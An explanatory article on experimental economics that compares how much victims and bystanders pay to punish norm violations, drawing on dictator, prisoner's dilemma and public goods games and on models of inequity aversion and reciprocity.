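# Victims' and bystanders' punishment of the same norm violation

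## What is punishment by a victim, and what is punishment by a bystander?

People who break a social rule can expect punishment from the person they wronged, and sometimes from people who only saw it happen. Psychologists and economists call punishment by the victim second-party punishment and punishment by a bystander third-party punishment (the wrongdoer is the first party). They study both mainly through small games played for real money.

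Suppose a market trader takes a twenty from a customer and knowingly gives her change for a ten. The customer notices, and so does a stranger standing behind her. Either of them could make a scene, which would take a few unpleasant minutes and might cost the trader some business. Only the customer has lost money. Does the stranger punish the trader as harshly as the customer does, and if not, why not?

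The rule that the trader broke is a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) uses the word for a group's rules, mostly informal, about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. A norm is more than a common habit like brushing your teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not others do. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. A violation is an act that breaks a norm.

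The victim is the person whose own payoff or standing the violation lowers. A bystander learns of the violation, but her own payoff is unchanged. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) drew this distinction in terms of money in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, and most later experiments follow them. Punishment is costly when the punisher gives up something of her own to lower the violator's payoff. Someone who cares only about her own earnings, and who plays once with strangers she will never identify, has no reason to pay that cost, so if she does punish, she must have another motive. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that a bystander has no personal stake in punishing. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper at a market stall may shop there again next week, or may enjoy looking brave in front of the other customers.

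### Four games, with punishment added

In Fehr and Fischbacher's basic dictator game, the dictator starts with 100 points and the recipient with none. The dictator may give the recipient any multiple of ten up to 50, and the recipient has no say. Because chance alone decided who was the dictator, Fehr and Fischbacher took an even split to be the norm, so the shortfall from 50 measures how bad the violation is. They then added a bystander with 50 points, which she could spend on "deduction points". Each one cost her 1 point and took 3 from the dictator. If the dictator gives 10 and keeps 90, a bystander who buys eight deduction points ends up with 42 and cuts the dictator to 66. The recipient still has 10, because nobody receives the deducted points.

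In the version where the victim punishes, the experimenters gave both players another 50 points before the punishment stage so that the recipient had money to punish with. After the same transfer of 10, the dictator has 140 points and the recipient has 60. Eight deduction points reduce these to 116 and 52.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if she rejects, neither gets anything. With 10 euros on the table and an offer of 2, a rejection costs the responder 2 euros and the proposer 8. Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026), in *Severity over source*, give the rejection of unequal offers as an example of second-party punishment. But the responder cannot choose how hard to punish, and the price of punishing changes with the offer: at an offer of 2, each euro she gives up takes 4 from the proposer, while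 at an offer of 4 it takes only 1.50. If people reject lower offers more often, the lower price of punishment may be part of the reason. A bystander version needs a third player with her own money. Letting her assign deduction points to the proposer is cleaner than letting her veto the division, because a veto also destroys the victim's 2 euros.

In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, both players received 10 points and chose whether to keep them or transfer them to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points transferred. Both players end with 30 points if both transfer, and with 10 if both keep. If only one transfers, the player who keeps (the "defector") ends with 40 and the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player earns 10 points more by keeping than by transferring, so players need some reason beyond these payoffs to cooperate.

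The punishment stage again comes in two forms. In the bystander's version, the bystander received 40 points and the two players received 15 more each. If the bystander uses four deduction points against a defector who now holds 55, the bystander is left with 36 and the defector with 43. In the victim's version, each player received 20 more and could punish the other, so the same four deduction points take the defector from 60 to 48 and the cheated partner from 20 to 16. An experimenter can also create bystanders without adding a third player, by letting a member of one pair punish a member of another. The case where only one player defected is the useful one for comparing roles. When both defected, each is both victim and violator, and it is less clear that either broke a norm, since many people think they owe cooperation only to those who cooperate.

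The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews (2012) put people in groups of four and gave each person 25 units. Each unit contributed to the common pool paid 0.5 units to every member, so it returned 2 units to the group but only half a unit to the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each earns 50. If one free rider keeps her 25, she earns 62.5 and the other three earn 37.5. Members could then spend units to reduce each other's earnings, and each unit spent removed 2. A contributor who spends 5 units to punish the free rider drops to 32.5 and reduces the free rider's earnings to 52.5.

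This game has probably produced the best-known evidence that people pay to punish, but it cannot separate victims from bystanders. Everyone who can punish the free rider has also lost 12.5 units to her, so every punisher is partly a victim. A bigger group can reduce each person's loss but not eliminate it. Carpenter and Matthews therefore ran two groups side by side. Contributions in one had no effect on earnings in the other, so the members of each group were bystanders to the other. This design separates the roles only if just one group can punish the other. If both can, a punisher may be returning a favour or hoping for one. It also helps that the bystanders have their own game to play, because a third player who can only punish may do so because she thinks she is expected to.

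### Asking in advance

Many of these experiments use the strategy method, in which the punisher says beforehand how she would respond to each possible action of the other player. In the dictator game, she enters a number of deduction points for a transfer of 0, for a transfer of 10 and so on, and the entry that matches the dictator's real choice takes effect. This method can produce much more data. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, cite a game in which only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on to their partners, so asking the partners in advance produced 66 responses instead of five.

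People may punish less when they decide in advance than when they are angry about something that has just happened. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods and found no difference in sixteen, a difference in four and mixed evidence in nine. Punishment was one of the areas where the method did seem to matter, with substantially lower levels when people decided in advance. In one experiment they describe, 42% of people punished a selfish choice they had just seen, but nobody chose to punish it when deciding in advance.

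The strategy method may reduce punishment by victims but not by bystanders. If so, experiments that use it will understate how much more victims punish. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, found that the method made no significant difference to bystanders. But its effect on victims is now in some doubt. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with over 8,000 participants, found no sign that the method changed how readily people reject unfair offers in a simplified ultimatum game. The method did reduce rejections of fair offers, apparently because people made fewer mistakes. Any bias is therefore probably modest.

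### The punishment gap

The punishment gap is how much the victim punishes a violation minus how much the bystander punishes the same violation. It is positive when victims punish more, as they did by a wide margin in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments. The gap is missing when it is about zero and reversed when bystanders punish more.

"More" can mean several things here: that a larger share of people punish at all, that each punisher spends more, or that punishment climbs more steeply as the violation gets worse. The share of punishers multiplied by the spending per punisher gives the average over everybody, zeros included, and this average is the figure people usually quote. It can hide a lot. Take 100 victims and 100 bystanders of one violation, with invented numbers:

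| | Victims | Bystanders | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who punish | 80% | 40% | +40 percentage points |
| Deduction points per punisher | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Average over all 100 people | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Victims are twice as likely as bystanders to punish the same norm violation, but bystanders who punish are twice as harsh as victims who punish, so the average punishment is the same.

Real data also look different depending on the measure. In the version of Carpenter and Matthews's experiment where only one group could punish across the line, 33% of participants punished inside their own group and 10% of those who could do so punished outside it. Average spending was 1.40 units inside and 0.20 outside. That is a ratio of seven to one, but dividing by the shares gives about 4.2 units per punisher against 2, or roughly two to one. Most of the gap came from how many people punished. (The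 numbers are small. Five sessions with four eligible people each make twenty possible bystander punishers, so 10% is two people.)

Measuring steepness requires at least two violations of different sizes. If *x* is the dictator's shortfall from an even split and *P* is the average number of deduction points, one can fit a line *P* = *a* + *bx* for each role and compare the two values of *b*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that victims assign an average of 2 deduction points when the dictator falls short by 10 and 18 when she falls short by 50, while bystanders assign 8 and 12. Both roles average 10 points, but the slope is 0.4 for victims and 0.1 for bystanders. Victims punish the mild violation less than bystanders do and the severe one more.

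The slope *b* also determines whether a dictator profits from keeping more. Each deduction point takes 3 points from her, so keeping one more point gains her 1 and loses her 3*b*, and punishment makes greed unprofitable only if *b* is above one third. With the invented victims, a dictator who transfers 0 instead of 40 gains 40 points and loses 48 to punishment. With the invented bystanders, she loses only 12 and ends up 28 points ahead.

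### Why researchers separate the roles

Punishment by bystanders matters partly because many violations hurt nobody in particular. Fehr and Fischbacher give the example of voting. Where people think everyone ought to vote, no single person suffers when a neighbour stays at home. Similarly, someone who slacks in a large team does very little harm to each colleague. If only victims punished, almost nobody would enforce norms like these.

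The voting argument shows that victims alone cannot sustain such norms, but it doesn't show that the norms depend on bystanders who give something up to punish violators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when researchers ask people to record how they respond to violations in daily life, direct confrontation is rare, and people mostly gossip about the violator or avoid them. Those who do confront a violator have often been wronged themselves or care about the person who was.

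The other reason is that a bystander's punishment is better evidence that the punisher holds the violator to a shared standard. Someone who has just lost money may simply want to hit back, without believing that any rule was broken, but a human bystander who pays to punish has no loss of her own to avenge. Retaliation by victims is common among animals. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, a framework for comparing norms across species, captive chimpanzees will punish another chimpanzee that steals from them, but experimenters have not been able to get them to collapse a food tray to stop a thief from enjoying what it took from another chimpanzee. Whether chimpanzees punish as bystanders is still an open question, because there are reports of them "policing" conflicts.

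Fehr and Fischbacher's claim that third parties' sanctions reveal the truly normative standards of behaviour seems too strong. In *An exploration of third and second party punishment in ten simple games*, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2012) had the same people punish both as victims and as bystanders, and found that many bystanders did not punish in an impartial or normative way. In the simple model that best fitted both roles, people are either selfish or inequity averse (they dislike earning less, or more, than those they compare themselves with). A bystander with 50 points who fines a dictator with 90 may just dislike having less than the dictator.

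## Do bystanders punish less when everything else is held equal?

In the experiments Fehr and Fischbacher designed to compare the two roles, victims punished two to three times as hard as bystanders. Among later comparisons, one found a ratio of seven to one, another found a difference too small to be statistically significant, and a third found no difference. The results vary partly because the experiments differed in what they held equal.

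### Bystanders on their own

Fehr and Fischbacher first studied bystanders alone. They recruited 66 students in Zurich for a three-player dictator game, and 22 of them became bystanders with 50 points each. At every transfer below an even split, about 60% of the bystanders punished the dictator. Average punishment rose from almost nothing at a transfer of 50 to 14 deduction points at a transfer of 0, which took 42 points from the dictator. Since about 40% of the bystanders spent nothing, the rest must have spent an average of around 23 points, nearly half their money, even though the dictator had taken nothing from them.

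Dictators still gained slightly by keeping more. The fitted slope was 0.28 deduction points for each point withheld, slightly below the one third at which punishment cancels the gain. A dictator who kept 10 more points lost 8.4 of them to punishment. Fehr and Fischbacher also asked the recipients how much punishment they expected. Their answers had a slope of 0.33, at which dictators would have gained almost nothing by keeping more.

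In the prisoner's dilemma, 24 of 72 students were bystanders. Eleven of them (45.8%) punished a player who had kept her points while her partner transferred his. The average was 3.35 deduction points across all 24 bystanders, or 7.3 across those who punished. When both players had kept their points, only five of the 24 punished, and the average across all 24 fell to 0.58. Bystanders hardly ever punished cooperators. Keeping the points drew almost six times as much punishment when the partner had transferred his, so bystanders were responding to more than that choice alone. A player who exploited a cooperator gained 10 points but lost about 9.8 more points to punishment than she would have by cooperating, so she roughly broke even.

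These games show that many people will pay to punish as bystanders, but not how their punishment compares with victims', because the victims had no power to punish. Comparing these bystanders with victims from another experiment would be risky, because those victims would have had different sums of money to spend and, unlike these bystanders, would have been playing a game themselves.

### One recipient, two tasks

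Fehr and Fischbacher therefore ran a new dictator experiment with 92 students, in which each recipient did two tasks. In the victim task she could punish her own dictator, and in the bystander task she could punish only a dictator from another pair. The tasks were otherwise the same. In both, her own dictator decided what she received, and the stakes and the price of punishment did not change. Recipients made their decisions by the strategy method, and dictators could now give away more than half.

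The bystander task also prevented recipients from trading favours by punishing each other's dictators. If the recipient in one pair could punish the dictator in a second pair, the recipient in that second pair could punish only a dictator in a third. Such trades would make bystanders look readier to punish than they are.

Carpenter and Matthews's results suggest that it matters a great deal whether both groups can punish each other. In their public goods game, when only one group could punish members of the other, people spent seven times as much on punishment inside their own group as outside it. When both groups could punish each other at the same time, average spending was 0.78 units inside and 0.65 outside. When one group decided after seeing how much the other had spent on punishing outsiders, the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 1.23 inside and 1.18 outside. Carpenter and Matthews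 attribute the extra punishment of outsiders to groups exchanging favours.

The order of the tasks also mattered. Recipients did not learn of the second task until they had finished the first, but bystander punishment was still 3.5 deduction points higher when the bystander task came first than when it came second. Perhaps people who have just dealt with their own dictator are less willing to spend money punishing a stranger's. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore tested the gap using only the task that each recipient did first. This made the test less precise, because it compared 24 victims with 22 different people acting as bystanders instead of comparing the same people in both roles. It did not inflate the gap, because including the bystanders' later decisions would have lowered their average and made the difference look bigger.

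### When cheating pays

Victims added 0.454 deduction points for each point the dictator withheld, and bystanders added 0.207. The difference between these rates was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only the victims' slope is above one third. When the victim could punish, a dictator who kept 10 more points lost 13.6 to punishment and ended up 3.6 points worse off. When only a bystander could punish, the same dictator lost 6.2 and ended up 3.8 points better off. Going all the way from an even split to giving nothing, she would lose about 18 points facing the victim and gain about 19 facing the bystander. (These figures come from straight lines fitted to the data. In the raw averages, the most profitable transfer in front of a bystander was 10, rather than 0.)

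The gap is also larger for worse violations. According to the fitted lines, victims and bystanders spend about the same on a dictator who falls 10 points short, but when she gives nothing, victims spend about 24 deduction points and bystanders about 15. In the raw averages, victims spend more than bystanders at every transfer below 50, so the lines probably understate the gap for mild violations. Still, an experimenter who tested only small shortfalls could easily have missed it.

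Some dictators seem to have anticipated the difference. The most common transfer was 50 when the victim could punish and 0 when only an outsider could, but the average transfer did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Fehr and Fischbacher recruited 94 students and again used only the first task, which left 48 people who could punish their own partner and 46 who could punish someone in another pair. The first group spent an average of 8.40 deduction points on a defector. The bystanders spent 3.09 if the defector had exploited a cooperator and 1.43 if the defector's partner had also defected.

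Punishers also spent a little on cooperators, so punishment outweighs the 10-point gain from defecting only if they spend at least 3.3 points more on a defector than on a cooperator. People punishing their own partner spent 7.7 points more, which left a defector about 13 points behind. Bystanders spent 2.5 points more on someone who exploited a cooperator, which left the defector 2.5 points ahead, though a second equally harsh bystander would have put the defector behind.

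### As willing, but less harsh

The average of 8.40 is not quite a figure for victims, because six of those 48 people had defected themselves. Someone who tries to exploit her partner and meets another defector isn't much of a victim. It is cleaner to compare only the people who had cooperated in their own pair:

| Punishers who had cooperated | Punishing their own partner | Punishing as bystanders |
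| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 42 | 31 |
| Punished a defector | 29 (69%) | 21 (67.7%) |
| Average deduction points, everyone | 9.21 | 3.65 |
| Average deduction points, punishers only | 13.3 | 5.4 |

The bystander column covers punishment of a defector who had exploited a cooperator. The last row is calculated from the others. The 42 victims assigned about 387 deduction points in total, an average of 13.3 for the 29 who punished. The 31 bystanders assigned about 113, an average of 5.4 for the 21 who punished.

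Victims and bystanders were about equally willing to punish, but victims spent more on it. If Fehr and Fischbacher had offered only a yes-or-no choice, they would have found almost no difference between the roles. A cooperator whose partner defected had only the extra 20 points that every player received, so the victims who punished gave up about two thirds of their points. Bystanders who had cooperated held either 20 or 50 points, depending on what their own partners did, so they had at least as many points to spend on punishment.

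One thing makes me-too willingness of this kind less certain than the percentages suggest.

The cooperators in the two conditions may have differed. When their own partner could punish them, 42 of 48 people cooperated, but when only an outsider could, 31 of 46 did. Those 31 had less to fear, so they may have been more attached to the norm than the average cooperator in the other condition, and therefore keener to punish. Among all participants, including defectors, 66.7% punished their own defecting partner and 58.7% punished as bystanders. This gap is modest and still far smaller than the gap in spending.

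In the dictator game, by contrast, about 26% of recipients did not punish at any transfer as victims, against about 39% as bystanders. These percentages match 12 and 18 of the 46 recipients, which suggests that everyone was counted once in each role. If so, the figures include decisions from the second task, and the order effect may again explain some of the difference. Even at face value, 74% of recipients punishing at least once as victims, against 61% as bystanders, explains only a small part of why the slope was more than twice as steep for victims. Most of the gap must also have come from how much people spent on punishment.

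### What a fair comparison has to match

Victims and bystanders have to be responding to the same violation, with the same act, the same harm to somebody and the same gain for the violator. Comparing the 8.40 points from the prisoner's dilemma with the 1.43 that bystanders spent when both players had defected would give a ratio of almost six to one, but much of that difference would arise because the first violation was serious and the second was mild.

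The punisher's wealth is harder to match, because the violation makes the victim poorer. An experimenter can give victims and bystanders equal money before the violation or equal money after it, but not both. Fehr and Fischbacher started both with 50 points, so a victim who received nothing from her dictator had 50 points to punish with, while a bystander who received 40 from hers had 90. They told each bystander how much she had received before she decided on punishment, so they could test whether the amount affected her decision. Each extra point she received was associated with 0.106 more deduction points, an estimate they could not distinguish from zero.

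In the third-party game of *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the bystander has 100 units, and a thief who takes 20 from someone else ends up with 90, so the bystander is richer than the thief whatever happens. If people punish partly to stop others getting ahead of them, as theories of inequity aversion predict, this bystander has less reason to punish than one with 50 units.

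Sanctions must also have the same price and the same effect on the violator, which rules out comparing bystanders who buy deduction points with victims who reject ultimatum offers.

The number of players can also affect the comparison. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* points out that experiments on victims usually have two players and experiments on bystanders three, and that people punish differently in front of an audience. Its own experiment used three players in both conditions.

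Who else can punish also matters. In Fehr and Fischbacher's matched experiments, each violator faced only one possible punisher in either condition, so bystanders knew that nobody else would punish if they didn't. In Carpenter and Matthews's game, the three people a free rider had cheated could also punish her, so a bystander from the other group could reasonably leave the punishment to them. This may be one reason why only 10% of Carpenter and Matthews's bystanders punished when favours were impossible, compared with about 60% in the three-player dictator game.

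Finally, each person should do only one task, or the experimenter should vary the order and check whether it matters. These controls leave in place the victim's loss, which is the difference under study. But a loss usually comes with anger or a sense of insult, and separating their effects from the effect of losing money requires other experiments.

### Does the gap survive in other experiments?

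Bystanders also punished less than victims in Carpenter and Matthews's public goods game, though the ratio of seven to one in total spending needs some adjusting. Each person could punish three people inside her group, as a victim, and four outside it, as a bystander. Spending per possible target was therefore about 0.47 units inside the group and 0.05 outside, a ratio of more than nine to one. However, victims also punished some members who had contributed more than the group's average, so part of their spending did not punish the violation. Bystanders directed their punishment at people who had contributed less than the average. Carpenter and Matthews also report spending per offence relative to what the punished player had kept, which was 0.15 inside the group and 0.07 outside. That is about two to one, close to the ratio of the slopes in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game.

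Leibbrandt and López-Pérez put the same people through ten short games about dividing money, with a punishment stage after each, and found that bystanders punished as intensely as victims did. This is the clearest result against a general gap, but it may not concern norm violations. *The Envious Punisher* (2008), an earlier version of the work, reports that people in both roles punished players who were richer than themselves, including players who had chosen the division with the largest total and players who had made no choice at all, and so had broken no norm. If much of the punishment was aimed at wealth, the result may show only that victims and bystanders were equally hostile to richer people, not that they would punish the same unfair act equally.

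Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring*, suggest that games about dividing money draw attention to who is richer, and that a prisoner's dilemma may bring out other motives. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game is also about dividing money, and the gap there was large. The order effect isn't an obvious explanation either, because in their data having the same people do both tasks made bystanders look milder.

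Goeschl and Jarke's own experiment includes the nearest thing to a replication. They had 134 students in Heidelberg play Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma in both roles, with half the sessions in each order. Normally a player enters one number of deduction points for a defector and another for a cooperator. Goeschl and Jarke charged players a fee to enter two different numbers and charged no fee if the numbers were the same. Entering the same number for both amounts to punishing someone without knowing what she did, so the fee is in effect the price of that information.

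For 22 of the students the fee was zero, which makes their game almost the same as the original. The table gives average deduction points, with the bystander figures for a player whose partner had cooperated:

| Fee | Victims, on a defector | Bystanders, on a defector | Victims, on a cooperator | Bystanders, on a cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (22 people) | 7.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
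| 5 (66 people) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 (46 people) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With no fee, victims spent an average of 7.6 points on punishing a defector and bystanders spent 6.0, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). In each role 16 of the 22 punished, so victims and bystanders were again equally willing to do so. Those who punished spent about 10.5 points on average as victims and 8.3 as bystanders. Goeschl and Jarke found a significant difference between victims and bystanders when the defector's partner had also defected, but that compares two different violations.

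Twenty-two people are too few to rule out a moderate gap, so I would not read the first row as evidence that the gap is zero.

 

The victims' average was close to the original 8.4, but the bystanders' average was nearly double the original 3.1, so the bystanders' harshness needs explaining. The players had 40 extra tokens instead of 20, and a token was worth only 0.10 euros, compared with 0.30 Swiss francs for a point in Zurich. Both changes make punishment easier to afford, but they also applied to victims, whose spending did not rise. The bystanders' higher average may be due to chance.

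Bystanders in Heidelberg spent 4.6 points more on punishing a defector who had exploited a cooperator than on punishing a cooperator. That is above the 3.3 points needed to make defection a losing choice, so a single bystander was enough to deter it in Heidelberg but not in Zurich.

When victims and bystanders had to pay a fee of 5 or 10 to find out whether a player had defected, only about a quarter to two fifths in either role punished a defector, down from nearly three quarters. At a fee of 10 the gap reversed, with bystanders spending 2.8 points on punishing a defector and victims 1.9. But bystanders also spent 1.5 points on punishing cooperators, compared with the victims' 0.3. The extra punishment a player could expect for defecting was nearly the same in both roles, so bystanders were punishing more people blindly, not enforcing the norm more strictly.

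Goeschl and Jarke tested two opposite predictions. Victims might be more willing to pay the fee because they want to hit back at the person who cheated them. Or bystanders might be more willing to pay it, if they resemble Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a disinterested judge who would want to be sure of punishing the right person. Neither prediction held. Of the 112 people who faced a fee, 20 paid it to punish selectively as victims and 19 did so as bystanders. More people punished blindly as bystanders than as victims (26 against 14), and fewer declined to punish at all (67 against 78).

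Both roles faced the same fee, which suits an experiment but probably doesn't reflect most real situations. The customer in the market knows which note she handed over, while the stranger behind her may have to ask. Victims who faced no fee spent 7.6 points on a defector, and bystanders who faced a fee of 5 spent 2.6. On those figures, a difference in information alone could widen a small gap to almost three to one.

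### How large is the gap overall?

Few experiments have directly compared how much victims and bystanders punish. In 2014 Goeschl and Jarke knew of only two direct comparisons in one-shot games besides Fehr and Fischbacher's: the public goods game and the ten division games. The meta-analyses of both roles that *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations* describes pool studies of brain activity. They suggest that punishment by bystanders is an extension of punishment by victims and relies on the same brain processes. This is little help in estimating the gap in punishment, because two people can use the same brain regions and still choose to spend very different amounts.

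The two prisoner's dilemma experiments are similar enough for a rough calculation. If Zurich and the no-fee group in Heidelberg are weighted by the number of punishers, victims assign an average of about 8.1 deduction points and bystanders 4.0, a ratio of about two to one. This ratio is crude because the players had different amounts of money and the Heidelberg students appear in both roles. With the same weighting, a lone bystander takes about 9.5 points more from a player who exploits a cooperator than from one who cooperates, slightly less than the 10 points gained by exploiting a cooperator.

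## Can self-interest explain the gap?

Victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments spent at least twice as much on punishment as bystanders did, although neither could earn anything by it, so wanting more money can't explain the gap. But a punisher can have a personal stake that doesn't show up in her earnings. She may hate being poorer than the person who cheated. She may want to discourage that person from mistreating her later, even if they won't interact again in the game. Or she may care about the victim, as people do about friends and relatives. A victim usually has a bigger stake of each kind than a stranger does, so any of them could produce a gap.

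### Being poorer than the dictator

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put the dislike of unequal payoffs into a formula. If a person has *x* and the person she compares herself with has *y*, her utility is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α is how much she minds each point she is behind, and β is how much she minds each point she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α. In bigger groups, the model averages the two penalties over everyone else.

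The formula gives exact predictions for the matched dictator game, in which the same recipients punished their own dictator in one task and a stranger's dictator in the other. The calculation assumes that the punisher compares herself only with the dictator she can punish. The dictator transfers *t* of his 100 points to the victim, and both players then receive another 50. The victim then has 50 + *t* points and the dictator has 150 − *t*, a gap of 100 − 2*t*. Each deduction point costs her 1 point and him 3, which narrows the gap by 2, so she must spend 50 − *t* points to close it.

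A bystander who received *s* from her own dictator has 50 + *s* points, which is 100 − *t* − *s* fewer than the other dictator has. She can close this gap by spending 50 − (*t* + *s*)/2 points on punishment.

While the punisher has less than the dictator, each point she spends costs her 1 and is worth 2α to her, so she punishes only if α is above one half. If it is, she continues until their payoffs are equal. For every extra point the dictator keeps, a victim of this type spends one more deduction point and a bystander spends half a point more, because the victim loses the point that the dictator gains and the bystander loses nothing.

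The predicted slopes are therefore in a ratio of 2 to 1. The observed slopes were 0.454 for victims and 0.207 for bystanders, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. If everyone either equalises or does nothing, these slopes imply that about 45% of victims and 41% of bystanders were equalisers, close enough that the true share could be the same in both groups. This is a good result for such a simple model.

The model does much worse on how much bystanders should punish at any given transfer. These are the deduction points that a punisher needs to draw level:

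| The punished dictator transferred | Victim | Bystander who received 0 | Bystander who received 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Subtracting the bystander's formula from the victim's gives a predicted gap of (*s* − *t*)/2, so the victim should punish more only if the bystander got more from her own dictator than the victim got from hers. A bystander who received nothing should punish more than the victim does whenever the victim received something. She should spend 25 points on a dictator who split the money evenly, because he is still richer than she is. The most common transfer to bystanders was 0, yet victims punished more at every transfer below 50.

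If 41% of bystanders were equalisers, those who received nothing should have spent an average of about 10 points punishing a dictator who split evenly. Fehr and Fischbacher's fitted figure is 2.1, with a standard error of 2.2. Each extra point that a bystander received should also have lowered her punishment of an unfair dictator by about 0.2 points. The estimate was instead an increase of 0.106 points, with a standard error of 0.085, which is too far from the prediction to be likely due to chance.

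Jordan and colleagues tested the same prediction by varying how much money bystanders started with. Poorer bystanders reported more envy, but they did not punish significantly more.

The model still fails if a bystander also compares herself with her own dictator, who is richer than she is and whom she cannot punish. Every point she spends on punishment then puts her further behind him, so she will punish only if α is above 2 instead of one half. The model would therefore predict that far fewer bystanders punish at all.

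### Rival models of fairness

Other economists have modelled punishment without making it depend on the punisher's own rank. In David Levine's model, people are willing to pay to hurt those who are selfish or spiteful. A dictator who gives nothing reveals the same selfishness whether the victim or a bystander can punish him, so the model predicts no gap between their punishments. It correctly predicts that the amount a bystander has received doesn't affect how much they punish, but it fails to explain why victims and bystanders punish differently.

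Models of pure reciprocity, such as Matthew Rabin's, assume that people repay unkindness done to them. They can explain why a victim punishes, but they predict that a bystander never will, because the dictator has done nothing to her. In the three-player dictator game, about 60% of bystanders punished.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels assume that people want their fair share of the total. In that three-player game, the bystander already held a third of the points (50 of 150), so under this assumption she had no reason to spend any on punishment. The prediction is the same for a poorer bystander. If she has 30 points out of 130 and spends one to take three from another player, she is left with 29 out of 126, a slightly smaller share than before.

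Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the size of the gap most closely, but Levine's explains one case better. When both players in the three-player prisoner's dilemma defected, each held 25 points and the bystander held 40. Five of the 24 bystanders still punished, though they already had more than either player. Levine's model can explain this if a defector looks greedy even when his partner also defects. The punishment was light, so this case alone is weak evidence for preferring Levine's model.

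### Loss without falling behind

In most games, a victim loses money and falls behind the cheat at the same time. Bone and Raihani (2015), in a paper on revenge and equality as motives for punishment, separated these two effects by varying how much money the players started with. They paired 4,912 people recruited online. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay to punish the thief. Depending on the starting amounts, the theft left the victim still ahead of the thief, level with him or behind him.

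When each cent spent on punishment took three cents from the partner, 4% of players punished a partner who had not stolen. This rose to 19% when the partner stole but the victim did not end up with less money than the partner, and to 34% when the victim did. Being robbed and falling behind therefore each added about 15 percentage points. Victims who punished after falling behind most often chose the exact amount that made the payoffs equal, while punishers who hadn't fallen behind most often chose the harshest option.

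Bone and Raihani also ran a version in which punishment cost the punisher as much as it took from the partner, so it could not reduce a thief's lead. Someone who cared only about relative payoffs would have no reason to punish in this version. The share of victims who punished a thief who had overtaken them fell to 10%, which was still higher than the 3% who punished partners who hadn't stolen.

Deutchman and colleagues (2021) tested the reverse case, in which someone ends up with less but has not been robbed. They describe the experiment in The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*. They paired thousands of participants and compared theft with a situation in which one player could give the other money at no cost to himself. If he refused, the money disappeared. Even without theft, people were more likely to punish when they ended up with less than the other player.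 Refusing to give when it costs nothing is mean, so the refusal may itself have broken a norm. But it was equally mean whether or not it left the other player with less, and people still punished more when it did. Revenge was the stronger motive, according to their research article, *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*.

All of these punishers had been victims themselves, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about the gap. If revenge for a personal loss is the stronger motive, a bystander of any rank lacks victims' main reason to punish, though she can still dislike being poorer than the thief.

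In the third-party game of *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the bystander lacks even that reason to punish, because she stays richer than the thief. After the theft she has 100 units, the thief 90 and the victim 50, and she can pay 10 to take 30 from the thief. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, punishing makes her worse off because she loses 10 units and because her total lead over the other two, which she dislikes, grows from 60 units to 70. Someone who cares about equality in general may still want to punish, because it reduces the total difference among the three players.

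Each of the 2,010 participants played this game and five others in which they were the possible victims. The researchers compared each person's twelve decisions with the pattern that each motive predicts. By far the largest group, 873 people, never punished. Another 129 punished only where theft had left them poorer than the thief, and never as bystanders. The relative-payoff account explains the punishment gap in these people. But 136 people punished in that case and also as bystanders, as a general egalitarian would. Only 24 matched the pattern for enforcing a norm against theft, and only 11 matched the pattern for revenge.

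The last figure seems to contradict Deutchman and colleagues. The strict classification may partly explain this. A person counted as vengeful only if she punished theft in all five games where she was the victim, including one where a computer decided to steal and one where punishment removed only as much as it cost. About 41% of participants fitted none of the patterns exactly. People probably have mixed motives, and an experiment that measures a motive's effect on average behaviour can detect it in people whom a strict classification would leave out.

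### Do victims punish for different things?

The relative-payoff account also implies that victims should care more than bystanders about the final division and less about the offender's intentions. Hechler and Kessler tested this online with 302 people in December 2020, in *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment*. They told participants that a player, here called Anna, was dividing ten units between herself and a recipient. Anna chose either to keep all ten or to split them evenly. A computer also produced a division, and a dice roll decided which one took effect. Anna could therefore choose to keep everything but end up with half, or choose to share but end up with everything.

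Participants were either recipients (the victims) or bystanders throughout, and they responded to all four combinations of Anna's choice and the outcome. Each time, they could spend up to five units on punishing Anna, who lost three units for each unit spent. They spent an average of 0.90 units when Anna had tried to keep everything and 0.71 when she had chosen to share. The outcome had a larger effect, with participants spending 1.04 units when it was unequal and 0.58 when it was equal. Overall, victims spent 1.05 units and bystanders 0.58, so victims spent about 1.8 times as much.

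Hechler and Kessler predicted that unequal outcomes would matter more to victims than to bystanders. They found no sign of this, although victims punished the same things more harshly than bystanders did.

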